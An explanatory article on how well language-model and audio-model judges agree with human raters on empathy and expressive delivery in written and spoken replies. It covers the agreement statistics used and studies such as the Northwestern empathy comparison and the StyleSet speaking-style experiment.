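# How reliably language models judge empathy and emotional expressiveness in generated speech

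## What a speech judge does and how its reliability is measured

A speech judge is a large AI model that takes in recorded speech and returns a score, a preference between recordings or a written assessment. Developers of voice assistants and speech synthesisers use such judges to estimate whether people will find a generated voice natural, expressive or, in a conversation about something painful, empathetic. They use the scores to compare rival systems and choose training recordings. Sometimes they also train another model to earn higher scores. The judge then serves as a reward model, and its mistakes shape the voice that users hear. In all these cases, developers assume that the judge's scores reflect what human listeners perceive.

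### The words of a reply and its delivery

Suppose a user says to a voice assistant, "My father died on Tuesday and I have to ring my brother." The assistant answers, "I'm so sorry. Would it help to work out what to say to him first?" The reply will probably sound kind if it is spoken slowly and quietly, with a pause after "sorry", but indifferent if it is spoken at the pace and pitch of a booking confirmation. A transcript would be the same in both cases because the difference is paralinguistic, meaning that it concerns how something is said: pitch, pace, loudness, pauses and the emotion in the voice. Delivery is the paralinguistic side of a reply as a listener perceives it. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of empathy in spoken dialogue, gives the example "It was a curious coincidence", which expresses delight in a warm voice and scepticism in a cool one.

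Psychologists usually divide empathy into cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's perspective, and affective empathy, which is an emotional response to what the other person feels. *Convergent Neural Correlates of Empathy and Anxiety During Socioemotional Processing* summarizes these as "I understand what you feel" and "I feel what you feel". A person can understand a feeling without sharing it, as in an example from *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* where someone sees a stranger crying and infers sadness without becoming sad.

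An empathy score measures how an assistant's reply comes across, not whether the assistant feels anything. Luo and colleagues ask how supportive the response feels, judged by its acknowledgement of feelings, perspective-taking and non-judgmental language. They separately ask how supportive it *sounds*, judged by tone of voice, pacing, pitch and pauses. The booking-confirmation reading would do well on the first question and badly on the second.

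Expressiveness is broader than empathy, since a football commentary can be very expressive without being empathetic. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Ear*, divide expressiveness into emotion, prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) and spontaneity (how unscripted the speech sounds). Researchers differ on whether more expressiveness is always better. Lin and colleagues measure emotion by arousal, roughly how activated the speaker sounds, so a livelier voice gets a higher emotion score. Under the rubric in *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a clip fails if its delivery is "too flat or too dramatic", and *ES4R* (2026) asks raters to favour warmer prosody and fitting pauses "without sounding exaggerated or insincere". A hushed reply to the bereaved user could score low on arousal and still meet the criteria in the other two papers. Two judges may therefore disagree about expressiveness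 only because their designers chose different criteria.

### Three ways for a model to score the reply

The cheapest method is a transcript judge, which scores the reply without its audio. A speech recogniser turns the reply into text, and a text-only language model receives that text together with the user's words and the scoring instructions. The judge can assess whether the reply acknowledges the death and offers sensible help, but it receives the same input for the slow reading and the brisk one. It will still give an answer if asked to rate delivery. Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, instructed their transcript judge to make its "best guess" where the text lacked the necessary information. Any accuracy in such guesses has to come from what the words suggest about the voice.

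Another method keeps the text-only model and gives it a written description of the sound. Chandra and colleagues built a system of this kind, called TRACE. Ordinary audio software measures each reply and writes the results into a structured file. The file for one sample reply records:

- a mean pitch of 139 hertz, with a standard deviation of 25;
- a speaking rate of 170 words a minute, or 206 with the pauses left out;
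- an emotion classifier's output, which is "neutral" with a score of 1.0;
- loudness figures, accent scores and several estimates of audio quality.

The language model compares the files for two replies and returns separate verdicts on content, voice quality and paralinguistics. A fixed rule then merges the three verdicts into one. On one test set, the reply with better content wins, and the voice matters only when content is tied. On another, a reply with unacceptable delivery cannot win, however good its words are. Whoever writes the rule therefore decides in advance how much delivery counts.

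Descriptions can take looser forms. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) adds tags for laughter and other non-verbal sounds to the transcript, while Luo and colleagues had an audio model write a prose caption of each voice. With every kind of description, a feature that is left out cannot affect the score, and an error in an emotion label carries over into the score.

A speech judge in the strict sense works from the recording itself. An audio encoder converts the waveform into a sequence of numerical vectors, which the language model processes along with the written instructions. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) sent two-channel recordings of customer-service calls directly to Google's Gemini models, with no transcription or measurement in between. ("LALM" stands for large audio language model, and "full-duplex" means that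 both parties can talk at once.) A judge of this kind receives the information that separates the two readings of the condolence, but that information may not affect the score, because the model can also recover the words from the recording and score the reply on them alone.

Audio also costs more to process. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge one test set of roughly 500 pairs, Chandra and colleagues spent $12.53 with audio, $4.16 with TRACE and $2.76 with transcripts.

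### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one clip on a scale, often 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it chooses the better of two clips. Pointwise scores measure how good a reply is in absolute terms, provided the judge applies the scale consistently across clips. Pairwise comparison does not need a consistent scale, but it is susceptible to position bias, a tendency to prefer the clip presented first (or second) regardless of quality. Evaluators check for this bias by presenting every pair in both orders.

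A pairwise test also needs a way to record ties. A judge that must name a winner will do so even when both replies are very poor, and a plain "tie" option doesn't show whether they were equally good or equally bad. Chandra and colleagues split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Their raters first decide whether each reply is acceptable and compare the two only if both pass.

The rubric is the set of written criteria and scale points that the judge must apply. Luo and colleagues define "Good" delivery as a warm, calm tone with patient pacing and natural pauses, "Fair" as slightly rushed or flat, and "Poor" as cold, harsh or mechanical. Sayyad and colleagues rate the naturalness of prosody on a five-point scale, where 1 is monotone and mechanical, 3 is recognisably synthetic but acceptable, and 5 is indistinguishable from a human. The brisk reading of the condolence could score high for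 natural prosody, because people do talk that way when they confirm bookings, but "Poor" for delivery. A claim that a judge rates speech well is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rubric it applied.

### Why developers want to replace listening tests

The usual human measure is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of the ratings, from 1 to 5, that listeners give the clips. Under the guidelines in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (2026), each listener gives a clip four ratings: whether the emotion suits the content, whether pitch and rhythm are rich and natural, whether the signal is clean, and how good the clip is overall. P.835, one of the International Telecommunication Union's standards for such tests, has separate ratings for the speech signal, the background noise and the overall quality. Chandra and colleagues modelled their separate verdicts on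 it.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes listening tests as the most direct measure, but slow, expensive and hard to run at every stage of development. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that a trained rater needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute call on eight qualities. At that rate, three raters covering 100 calls a week need about 35 hours, while using a model costs a few dollars. Cheap automatic predictors of MOS existed before large audio models, but developers usually train them to reproduce one particular rating. These predictors reveal little about what in the sound produced the rating, and they may fail on a new kind of listening test. A large model should be more flexible, because a developer can change what it rates by rewriting the rubric.

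### Measuring agreement

Researchers test whether a judge could replace human listeners by giving both the same clips and comparing their judgments. They use several statistics to measure agreement, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same judge.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect inverse relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect direct relation). Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so it depends only on the order of the clips. If listeners' average scores for five clips are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge using a 100-point scale gives the same clips 10, 12, 15, 30 and 95, Spearman is 1 because the order matches exactly. Pearson is about 0.83 because the judge's first three scores are close together and the last is much higher than the rest.

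Neither correlation detects a judge that is uniformly too strict, as *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, points out. If listeners score three clips 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2 and 3, both correlations are perfect. But a developer who releases only clips that the judge scores at least 3 would reject the first two, which the listeners found acceptable.

The share of scores within one point of the human average reveals that problem, since in this example it is zero. But this measure can make a judge look more reliable than it is when most clips are about equally good. A judge that gives every clip a 4 is within one point of any human average between 3 and 5, even though it doesn't distinguish between clips at all. For pairwise verdicts, the simplest measure is the share of choices that match the human ones. Random guessing matches half the time with two options,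 a third with three and a quarter with four.

Chance-corrected statistics try to subtract such luck. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what the two raters would reach if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them to clips at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

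For example, two raters might score the same ten clips and each give nine 5s and one 4, with the 4s on different clips. They agree on eight of the ten clips, or 80%. By chance, they would both give a 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both give a 4 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. The table compares this case with one in which the raters also agree on eight clips, but each gives five 5s and five 4s.

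| Statistic | Nine 5s and one 4 each | Five 5s and five 4s each |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 80% | 80% |
| Scores within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.06 | 0.62 |

Krippendorff's alpha, in the last row, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and can treat ratings of 5 and 1 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 5 and 4. It differs slightly from kappa here because it corrects for small samples.

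Statisticians call the result in the left-hand column the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a study in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". In the paper's rebalanced version, with 27 shared "yes" verdicts and 26 shared "no" verdicts, agreement was still 88% but kappa rose to 0.77.

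A low kappa on such data is a reason to doubt that 80% agreement shows the raters are reliable. Raters who each gave 5s at random nine times in ten would also agree about 82% of the time, so the ten clips cannot distinguish careful raters from careless ones. A more varied set of clips would help. The same caution applies to speech judges whenever most clips in a test are good and nearly every score is a 4 or a 5.

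Researchers compute these figures at two levels. Clip-level agreement compares the judge with humans on single clips or pairs. System-level agreement averages each voice system's scores over many clips, then compares the rankings. Averaging cancels random errors, so a judge that is unreliable on single clips can still rank systems well. But these rankings often cover only a few systems. With seven, a judge that swaps two separate pairs of neighbours still reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.93.

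### Reliability, validity and the human yardstick

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer when asked again, or the same answer as other raters. It is valid if its score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow the distinction from the social sciences, where random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first of two answers, which makes it perfectly repeatable but worthless. Agreement between several judges does not guarantee validity either, since models can share a tendency that people do not have, as *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found with legal texts.

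A subtler failure, which matters more for speech, is that a judge can agree with listeners without measuring delivery. In ordinary recordings, kind words and a kind voice tend to occur together, so a judge that scores only the words may agree quite well with listeners who rated the voice. Chandra and colleagues found a version of this problem when they compared judges with overall human preferences between spoken replies. A transcript judge matched those preferences more often than a speech judge did (60% against 51%, with somewhat different prompts). To show that delivery affects a score, an experimenter has to hold the words fixed and change the voice, as in the two readings of the condolence.

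Human-human agreement is the usual standard for a speech judge because no instrument measures empathy independently of listeners. If two attentive people often disagree about a clip, no judge can match them both, so *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats human performance as a realistic upper bound. However, a judge can agree with the average of several raters more closely than two individuals agree with each other, because the average is less noisy than any one rater's scores. The comparison is fair only if the judge and the human it would replace are compared with the same target. Low human agreement is also easy to match. If two listeners' scores correlate at 0.1, a judge whose scores correlate with theirs at 0.1 has equalled human agreement, but its scores give almost no information about the clips.

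The human ratings may themselves lack validity. Chehbouni and colleagues note that much human evaluation of generated text has vague instructions and undefined criteria, and listening tests can have the same flaws. If the form asks only for "empathy", one listener may rate the words and another the voice. Their average then mixes the two in unknown proportions, and so does the score of any judge that reproduces it.

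## Judging empathy in written conversations: experts, crowd workers and models

Studies of written conversations show how well a language model can judge a supportive reply when there is no vocal delivery to assess. A model that judges speech from a transcript can be expected to do no better than this. The most detailed comparison comes from Northwestern University. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, compares ratings of the same 200 conversations by communication experts, crowd workers and language models. In each conversation, one person describes a personal difficulty and another tries to help. The difficulties range from workplace setbacks to self-harm, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

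### The Northwestern comparison

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own framework, meaning a set of rating questions and a scale:

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions on a five-point scale. One is whether the responses show an understanding of the speaker's feelings, and the others cover relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME, designed for online mental health support, has three questions on a three-point scale. "Explorations", for example, is whether the reply tries to explore the other person's experiences and feelings.
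- Perceived Empathy has nine questions on a seven-point scale. Most concern how the reply would make its recipient feel, such as understood, validated or cared for.
- Lend an Ear, the team's own framework, has six questions on a five-point scale. Three describe good support, such as encouraging the other person to elaborate, and three describe failings, such as dismissing emotions.

Each expert gave 1,050 ratings, covering 21 questions with 50 conversations per question. The three experts together gave 3,150 ratings, as did the three models, and there are 2,844 crowd ratings. The experts were two senior communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, and all three were also authors on the paper.

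The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Their prompt contained a guide to empathic listening and, for each dataset, three examples scored by experts. The crowd workers had no examples scored by these experts, so some of the models' advantage over them may come from the prompt.

The table shows agreement on selected questions, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The expert column gives the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other columns give the agreement of Gemini's ratings, or the average crowd rating, with the median of the three experts' ratings.

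| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging Elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional Reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing Emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
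| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Experts agreed with each other most on practical advice and least on fluency. Gemini's ratings were closest to the experts' on encouraging elaboration, while crowd workers' ratings were closest on emotional reactions. Both were furthest from the experts on dismissing emotions.

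Gemini's 0.60 does not make it better than an expert, because the median of three experts' ratings is a less noisy target than one expert's ratings. A supplementary table gives somewhat lower figures for Gemini, with medians across the 21 questions of 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. "Near-expert" is therefore a fair description of Gemini and Claude, but not of GPT-4o.

In the supplementary table, no model scores above 0.14 on the question about dismissing emotions with either of two prompting styles, although the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations. This failure is more worrying than the averages suggest, because a developer screening replies to distressed users would presumably want to catch dismissive ones first.

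### Whose judgment should count

Crowd workers rated replies higher than the experts did on 18 of the 21 questions. They also interpreted the same reply in incompatible ways. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats a particular person's trouble as everyone's. One crowd worker agreed, but others marked the reply as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding. Averaging several crowd ratings did not eliminate the difference from the experts' ratings, and neither did the hour of training that the EPITOME raters had received.

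In the Perceived Empathy data, however, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel, and crowd ratings matched these self-reports better than expert ratings did (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers and support seekers both rated generously, which would explain some of the agreement. Even so, the low expert kappa means that a judge trained to imitate experts might predict very little about how supported a user feels.

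The argument for using experts is that people can like a reply that is bad for them. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared how lay raters, two clinically trained raters and two newer models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, identified replies that endorse a distressed person's own account of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend acted out of malice. A majority of lay raters spotted only 60% of the endorsements that both trained raters had marked. The models' kappas with the trained raters' average were 0.63 and 0.65, while the trained raters' kappa with each other was only 0.40. However, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, found that lay people reliably recognise replies that meet the experts' criteria as more empathic. They seem to be weaker at noticing particular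 faults in an otherwise warm reply.

"Agrees with humans" can mean agreement with experts, bystanders or recipients. These groups can rate the same conversation differently, so a model judge that agrees well with one group may agree poorly with another.

### Agreement depends on the question

Matthew Groh, one of the Northwestern researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The evidence is that, across the 21 questions, Gemini tended to agree more with experts when the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67). The corresponding correlation for crowd workers was 0.17.

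Experts and Gemini mostly did well on questions about features visible in the text, such as whether a reply asked a question or gave advice. Experts had more trouble deciding whether a reply demonstrated understanding. This pattern had exceptions. Gemini matched the median expert rating fairly well on "Interpretations", where pairs of experts often disagreed, and failed on "Dismissing Emotions", where they agreed moderately.

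Kumar and colleagues also argue that expert agreement is a better yardstick than accuracy against a single correct label. Many evaluations treat the experts' median rating as the truth and report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100. On a rating scale, this has several defects:

- Exact matching counts a 5 instead of a 6 as a complete miss, just like a 1 instead of a 7.
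- The score falls as the scale gets longer. The experts' own average F1 was 63.9 on EPITOME's three-point scale and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, although by kappa they agreed *better* on Perceived Empathy.
- Reducing the scale to yes or no makes the result depend on the cut-off. In one comparison between an expert and the crowd, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 according to where the line fell.

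Expert agreement also shows whether a question has a stable answer. If experts barely agree, a judge's low score may be due to the question rather than the judge. But expert agreement can be too lenient a standard. These experts had little joint training on the frameworks, and Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound on what experts could achieve.

High agreement can also hide overlap between questions. On eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, a rater's answer was almost predictable from their other answers. A rater who uses one overall impression to answer "understood", "validated" and "seen" will look reliable on all three.

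Writing a clearer rubric may not be enough to fix a model judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a version of this approach with five model judges. They found the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither measure clearly improved. None of the tasks involved rating empathy, so the result may not carry over. Still, it suggests another explanation for the Northwestern pattern, which is that judges may do well on questions about advice because advice is easy to spot, not because the questions are carefully worded. If so, a developer could raise agreement by replacing "Does the reply show understanding?" with "Does the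 reply contain a question?", but the new score would measure something narrower.

### Good rankings and inflated scores

A judge may put replies in the right order and still score them all too high. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) separated ranking errors from inflated scores with a benchmark called MentalAlign-70k. It contains 1,000 counselling conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Four model judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) did the same, each giving 70,000 ratings. Four of the qualities (guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety) are grouped as cognitive support, and the other three (empathy, helpfulness and understanding) as affective resonance.

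They measured agreement with intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the things rated. The consistency version ignores a constant offset between judge and experts, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. The ranges below cover the four judges and exclude each judge's scores for its own model family.

| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
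|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

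Empathy had high consistency but the largest inflation. The experts' average was about 4.0, while the judges' averages were between 4.6 and 4.8, close to the top of the scale. The poor figures for safety are harder to interpret because the experts' averages for the nine models were all between 4.46 and 4.96, so there was little difference between the models to rank.

Badawi and colleagues suggest that calibration can correct a constant bias, for example by subtracting 0.8 from a judge's scores if they are always 0.8 points too high. That might work for comparing systems, but these system-level correlations are calculated from nine averages over 1,000 conversations, and their uncertainty is large. GPT-4o's consistency on empathy has a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.89. For single replies, the paper's mean squared errors imply that a typical error of nearly 0.9 points would remain after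 subtracting each judge's average inflation. Some of that error comes from the human ratings, but it is still too large for a developer to trust the difference between a 4 and a 5 on one reply.

The same combination appears in *Mind Companion* (2026). A model judge gave GPT-5.2's therapy replies an average of 6.65 and experts gave them 5.30, but both ranked them above the human therapist's replies. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's scores followed those of trained annotators most closely on empathy and respectful tone, but the study measured this with Spearman correlation, which can't show whether the scores were inflated.

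### A panel of models against blinded raters

Pairwise comparison avoids the inflation problem, since a judge cannot be too generous to both replies. *HEART* (2026) tested it on 300 multi-turn support dialogues, 20 of them rewritten to make the person seeking help angry or resistant. People and language models each wrote the next supportive message. Human raters compared pairs of messages without a rubric and without knowing who had written them. A panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini models compared them using a rubric with five dimensions, including empathic responsiveness and attunement to the details of the conversation.

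Across 1,125 comparisons, humans and models agreed 78.7% of the time, and humans agreed with one another 79.5% of the time. On pairs where the five human raters had no clear consensus and the models' rankings were also mixed, human-model agreement fell to 61.3%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. When the models disagreed with the human choice, they tended to choose warm but generic replies such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

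The model judges agreed with each other 85.9% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with people. They probably share some of this bias toward generic warmth, and if so, adding more models to the panel would not remove it. Training an assistant on their judgments could lead it to console everyone in the same words.

### From text to speech

None of these studies tested vocal delivery. A judge that reads only the transcript would give a slow and a brisk reading of the same condolence the same score, no matter how closely it agreed with experts.

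Some of the Northwestern questions, such as whether a reply contains advice, would work the same way for speech. The answers to others would depend on tone. "We all wish things were different" can be a brush-off or, said with a sigh, an expression of fellow feeling, so experts who heard it might reverse their ratings. The kappas for warmth and dismissiveness therefore cannot serve as estimates of agreement on spoken replies, even between human raters. Listeners might agree more than readers if tone clarifies ambiguous words, or less if some attend to the words and others to the voice. Researchers can find out only by having people and speech judges rate the same recordings.

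## Scoring speaking style with GPT-4o-audio and Gemini: the StyleSet experiment

Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), from National Taiwan University and Microsoft, ran an early experiment in which people and speech judges rated the same recordings. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, they compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human raters on a set of speaking tasks called StyleSet. They concluded that Gemini agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

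Earlier results were discouraging. In *S2S-Arena*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked two models which of two spoken replies was better. GPT-4o-realtime matched the human choice 30.2% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 25.6%. Random guessing would score 50% if the judges always named a winner, so some of their answers may have been unusable. Jiang and colleagues had converted the judging instructions into synthetic speech and combined them with the clips, which may have confused the models. Chiang and colleagues gave the instructions as text. But using a newer model probably mattered more than writing the instructions, because in a later version of *S2S-Arena*, which still used spoken instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched human choices 82.9% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 83.7% of the pairs they both judged.

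### Two speaking tasks

In StyleSet's style-instruction task, a speech-generating model has to say each of 20 sentences in a specified way. Many of the instructions are detailed. For "Oh, great. Because that's exactly what we needed right now—another disaster", the model must sound sarcastic, prolong "Oh", stress "exactly", pause before "another disaster" and speak moderately fast. The simulated user first asks for the sentence without any style, then again in the required style, because models in preliminary tests had trouble with both requests at once.

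A clip scores 1 if the model leaves out or adds words, regardless of style. If the words are right, the clip scores 2 for following none of the style instructions, 3 for less than half, 4 for more than half and 5 for all of them.

The role-play task gives no style instructions, so the model has to work out a suitable delivery from the situation. Chiang and colleagues took 20 situations from IEMOCAP, a collection of scripted and improvised conversations between two people. In one, a woman with a newborn baby is about to leave for army service abroad, and her husband opens with "So you're leaving tomorrow." The same model plays both parts for 20 turns. The researchers put two seconds of silence between turns because some models have only one voice, and their dialogues would otherwise sound like monologues. They cut each dialogue to at most a minute.

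Raters scored the style of each dialogue from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the model failed at the role-play, and a 2 means that the wording was poor, regardless of the delivery. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 mean that the wording was good and the delivery was poor, somewhat natural or largely natural, respectively. Raters also judged realism by answering yes or no to whether the dialogue was likely to come from real people.

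Four models performed both tasks: GPT-4o-audio, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini-audio, Step-Audio and Qwen-2.5-Omni. Together they produced 80 clips per task. For comparison, raters also scored the original human recordings of the role-plays.

### Scores from people and judges

Chiang and colleagues recruited four native English speakers for each task through an internal platform and the online recruitment service Prolific. These raters received nearly the same instructions as the model judges, which could reason in writing before scoring. The researchers sampled five responses from each judge per clip and apparently averaged the scores, since the published realism results include figures such as 0.97 that 20 majority votes could not produce.

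The table shows the average scores. GPT-4o-audio was judging its own family's output in the rows for the two OpenAI models.

| Speaker | Style instructions: humans | Gemini | GPT-4o-audio | Role-play style: humans | Gemini | GPT-4o-audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | – | – | – | 4.03 | 4.65 | 4.32 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.71 | 3.39 | 4.34 | 4.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 4.13 | 4.18 |
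| Step-Audio | 2.30 | 2.96 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 3.26 | 3.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni | 2.15 | 2.46 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 3.09 | 3.62 |

People and both judges ranked GPT-4o-audio first on the style instructions. Their rankings of the other three models differed, but the human averages for those three were within a quarter of a point of each other. On the role-plays, Gemini's scores followed the main pattern in the human scores, with recordings of real people highest, the OpenAI models in the middle and the other two models lowest.

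Gemini's role-play scores were also 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than the human ones. Badawi and colleagues found the same inflation in written counselling. If a developer required an average of 4 before releasing a voice, both OpenAI models would pass with Gemini as the judge, although human listeners gave them about 3.3. On realism, Gemini exaggerated the differences between models. It classed 1% of Step-Audio's dialogues and 64% of GPT-4o-mini-audio's as likely to be human, while people classed 25% and 43% that way.

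### Gemini compared with one human rater

Chiang and colleagues based their main conclusion on Pearson correlations across the 80 clips in each task. The human figure is the average correlation between pairs of raters, and each judge's figure is its average correlation with the individual raters. The table gives these results and some estimates, which are calculated from the published correlations and are not in the paper.

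| Correlation with one human rater | Style instructions | Role-play style |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.355 | 0.305 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.319 |
| Average of two other humans (estimate) | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Average of four other humans (estimate) | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Perfect judge (estimate) | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Gemini's correlation is higher than the human one on both tasks. But the comparison favors the model judges, because each of their scores is an average of five responses, while each human gave only one rating.

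Humans would benefit from averaging too. If the correlation between two individual raters is r, the average of k raters should correlate with one further rater at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

The Spearman–Brown formula is a standard way to estimate how much more reliable a test becomes as it gets longer. For two raters on the style instructions, it gives 0.596 × √(2 / 1.596), or about 0.67. Gemini therefore did better than one rater but slightly worse than two on this task, and about as well as two on the role-plays. GPT-4o-audio did much worse than one rater on the style instructions.

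Chiang and colleagues do not report correlations for single responses, so it is unclear how much the five samples helped Gemini. They probably helped less than averaging five people would, because responses from the same model share its systematic errors. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found a similar limit with a text judge, GPT-5, whose ratings were about as informative as the average of two people's. Adding human raters substantially improved the group's correlation with the general opinion, but averaging several GPT-5 judges brought only modest gains. A single Gemini response might therefore still come close to a single human rating.

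Chiang and colleagues tested Gemini at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The correlation on the style instructions stayed between 0.640 and 0.649. This is reassuring for a developer who also averages five responses, but less informative for one who samples a single response to save money, because averaging hides much of the extra randomness.

A fairer test would give the model and the human one rating each. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a procedure like this, which draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with a model's rating and checks that agreement within the group does not fall by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items are often enough, slightly more than StyleSet's 80 clips per task. Language models passed in roughly half of the trials on real data.

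The small number of clips also makes the correlations imprecise. Chiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but we can estimate them roughly with Fisher's method, which converts a correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n clips. For Gemini's 0.640, this gives a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.75. The human figure of 0.596 is well inside that interval, so the experiment is too small to show whether Gemini is slightly better or worse than one human rater. The uncertainty may be larger, because the method assumes the 80 clips are unrelated, and they are 20 sentences each spoken by four models.

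### Low human agreement on the role-plays

Both judges exceeded the human-human correlation on the role-plays, and Chiang and colleagues infer that using them is "at least as good as using human evaluators". This is true only if the alternative is a single listener. The human-human correlation was 0.253, so one person's scores account for about 6% of the variation in another's, which is too little to justify relying on one person's score for a dialogue. Gemini's scores account for about 10%. Listening tests average the scores of several people because individuals disagree this much, and Gemini falls short of the estimate for an average of four listeners.

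Disagreement among listeners limits how closely any judge's scores can correlate with theirs, so the low correlations do not prove that Gemini is a poor judge. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows that the highest achievable correlation with a set of ratings is the square root of the correlation between two independent sets of such ratings. For one listener's role-play scores, the limit is √0.253, or about 0.50. Gemini's correlation of 0.319 is 63% of that limit, compared with 83% of the corresponding limit on the style instructions. Gemini's role-play scores seem to reflect a fair part of what listeners had in common, but less than when the instructions named specific things to listen for.

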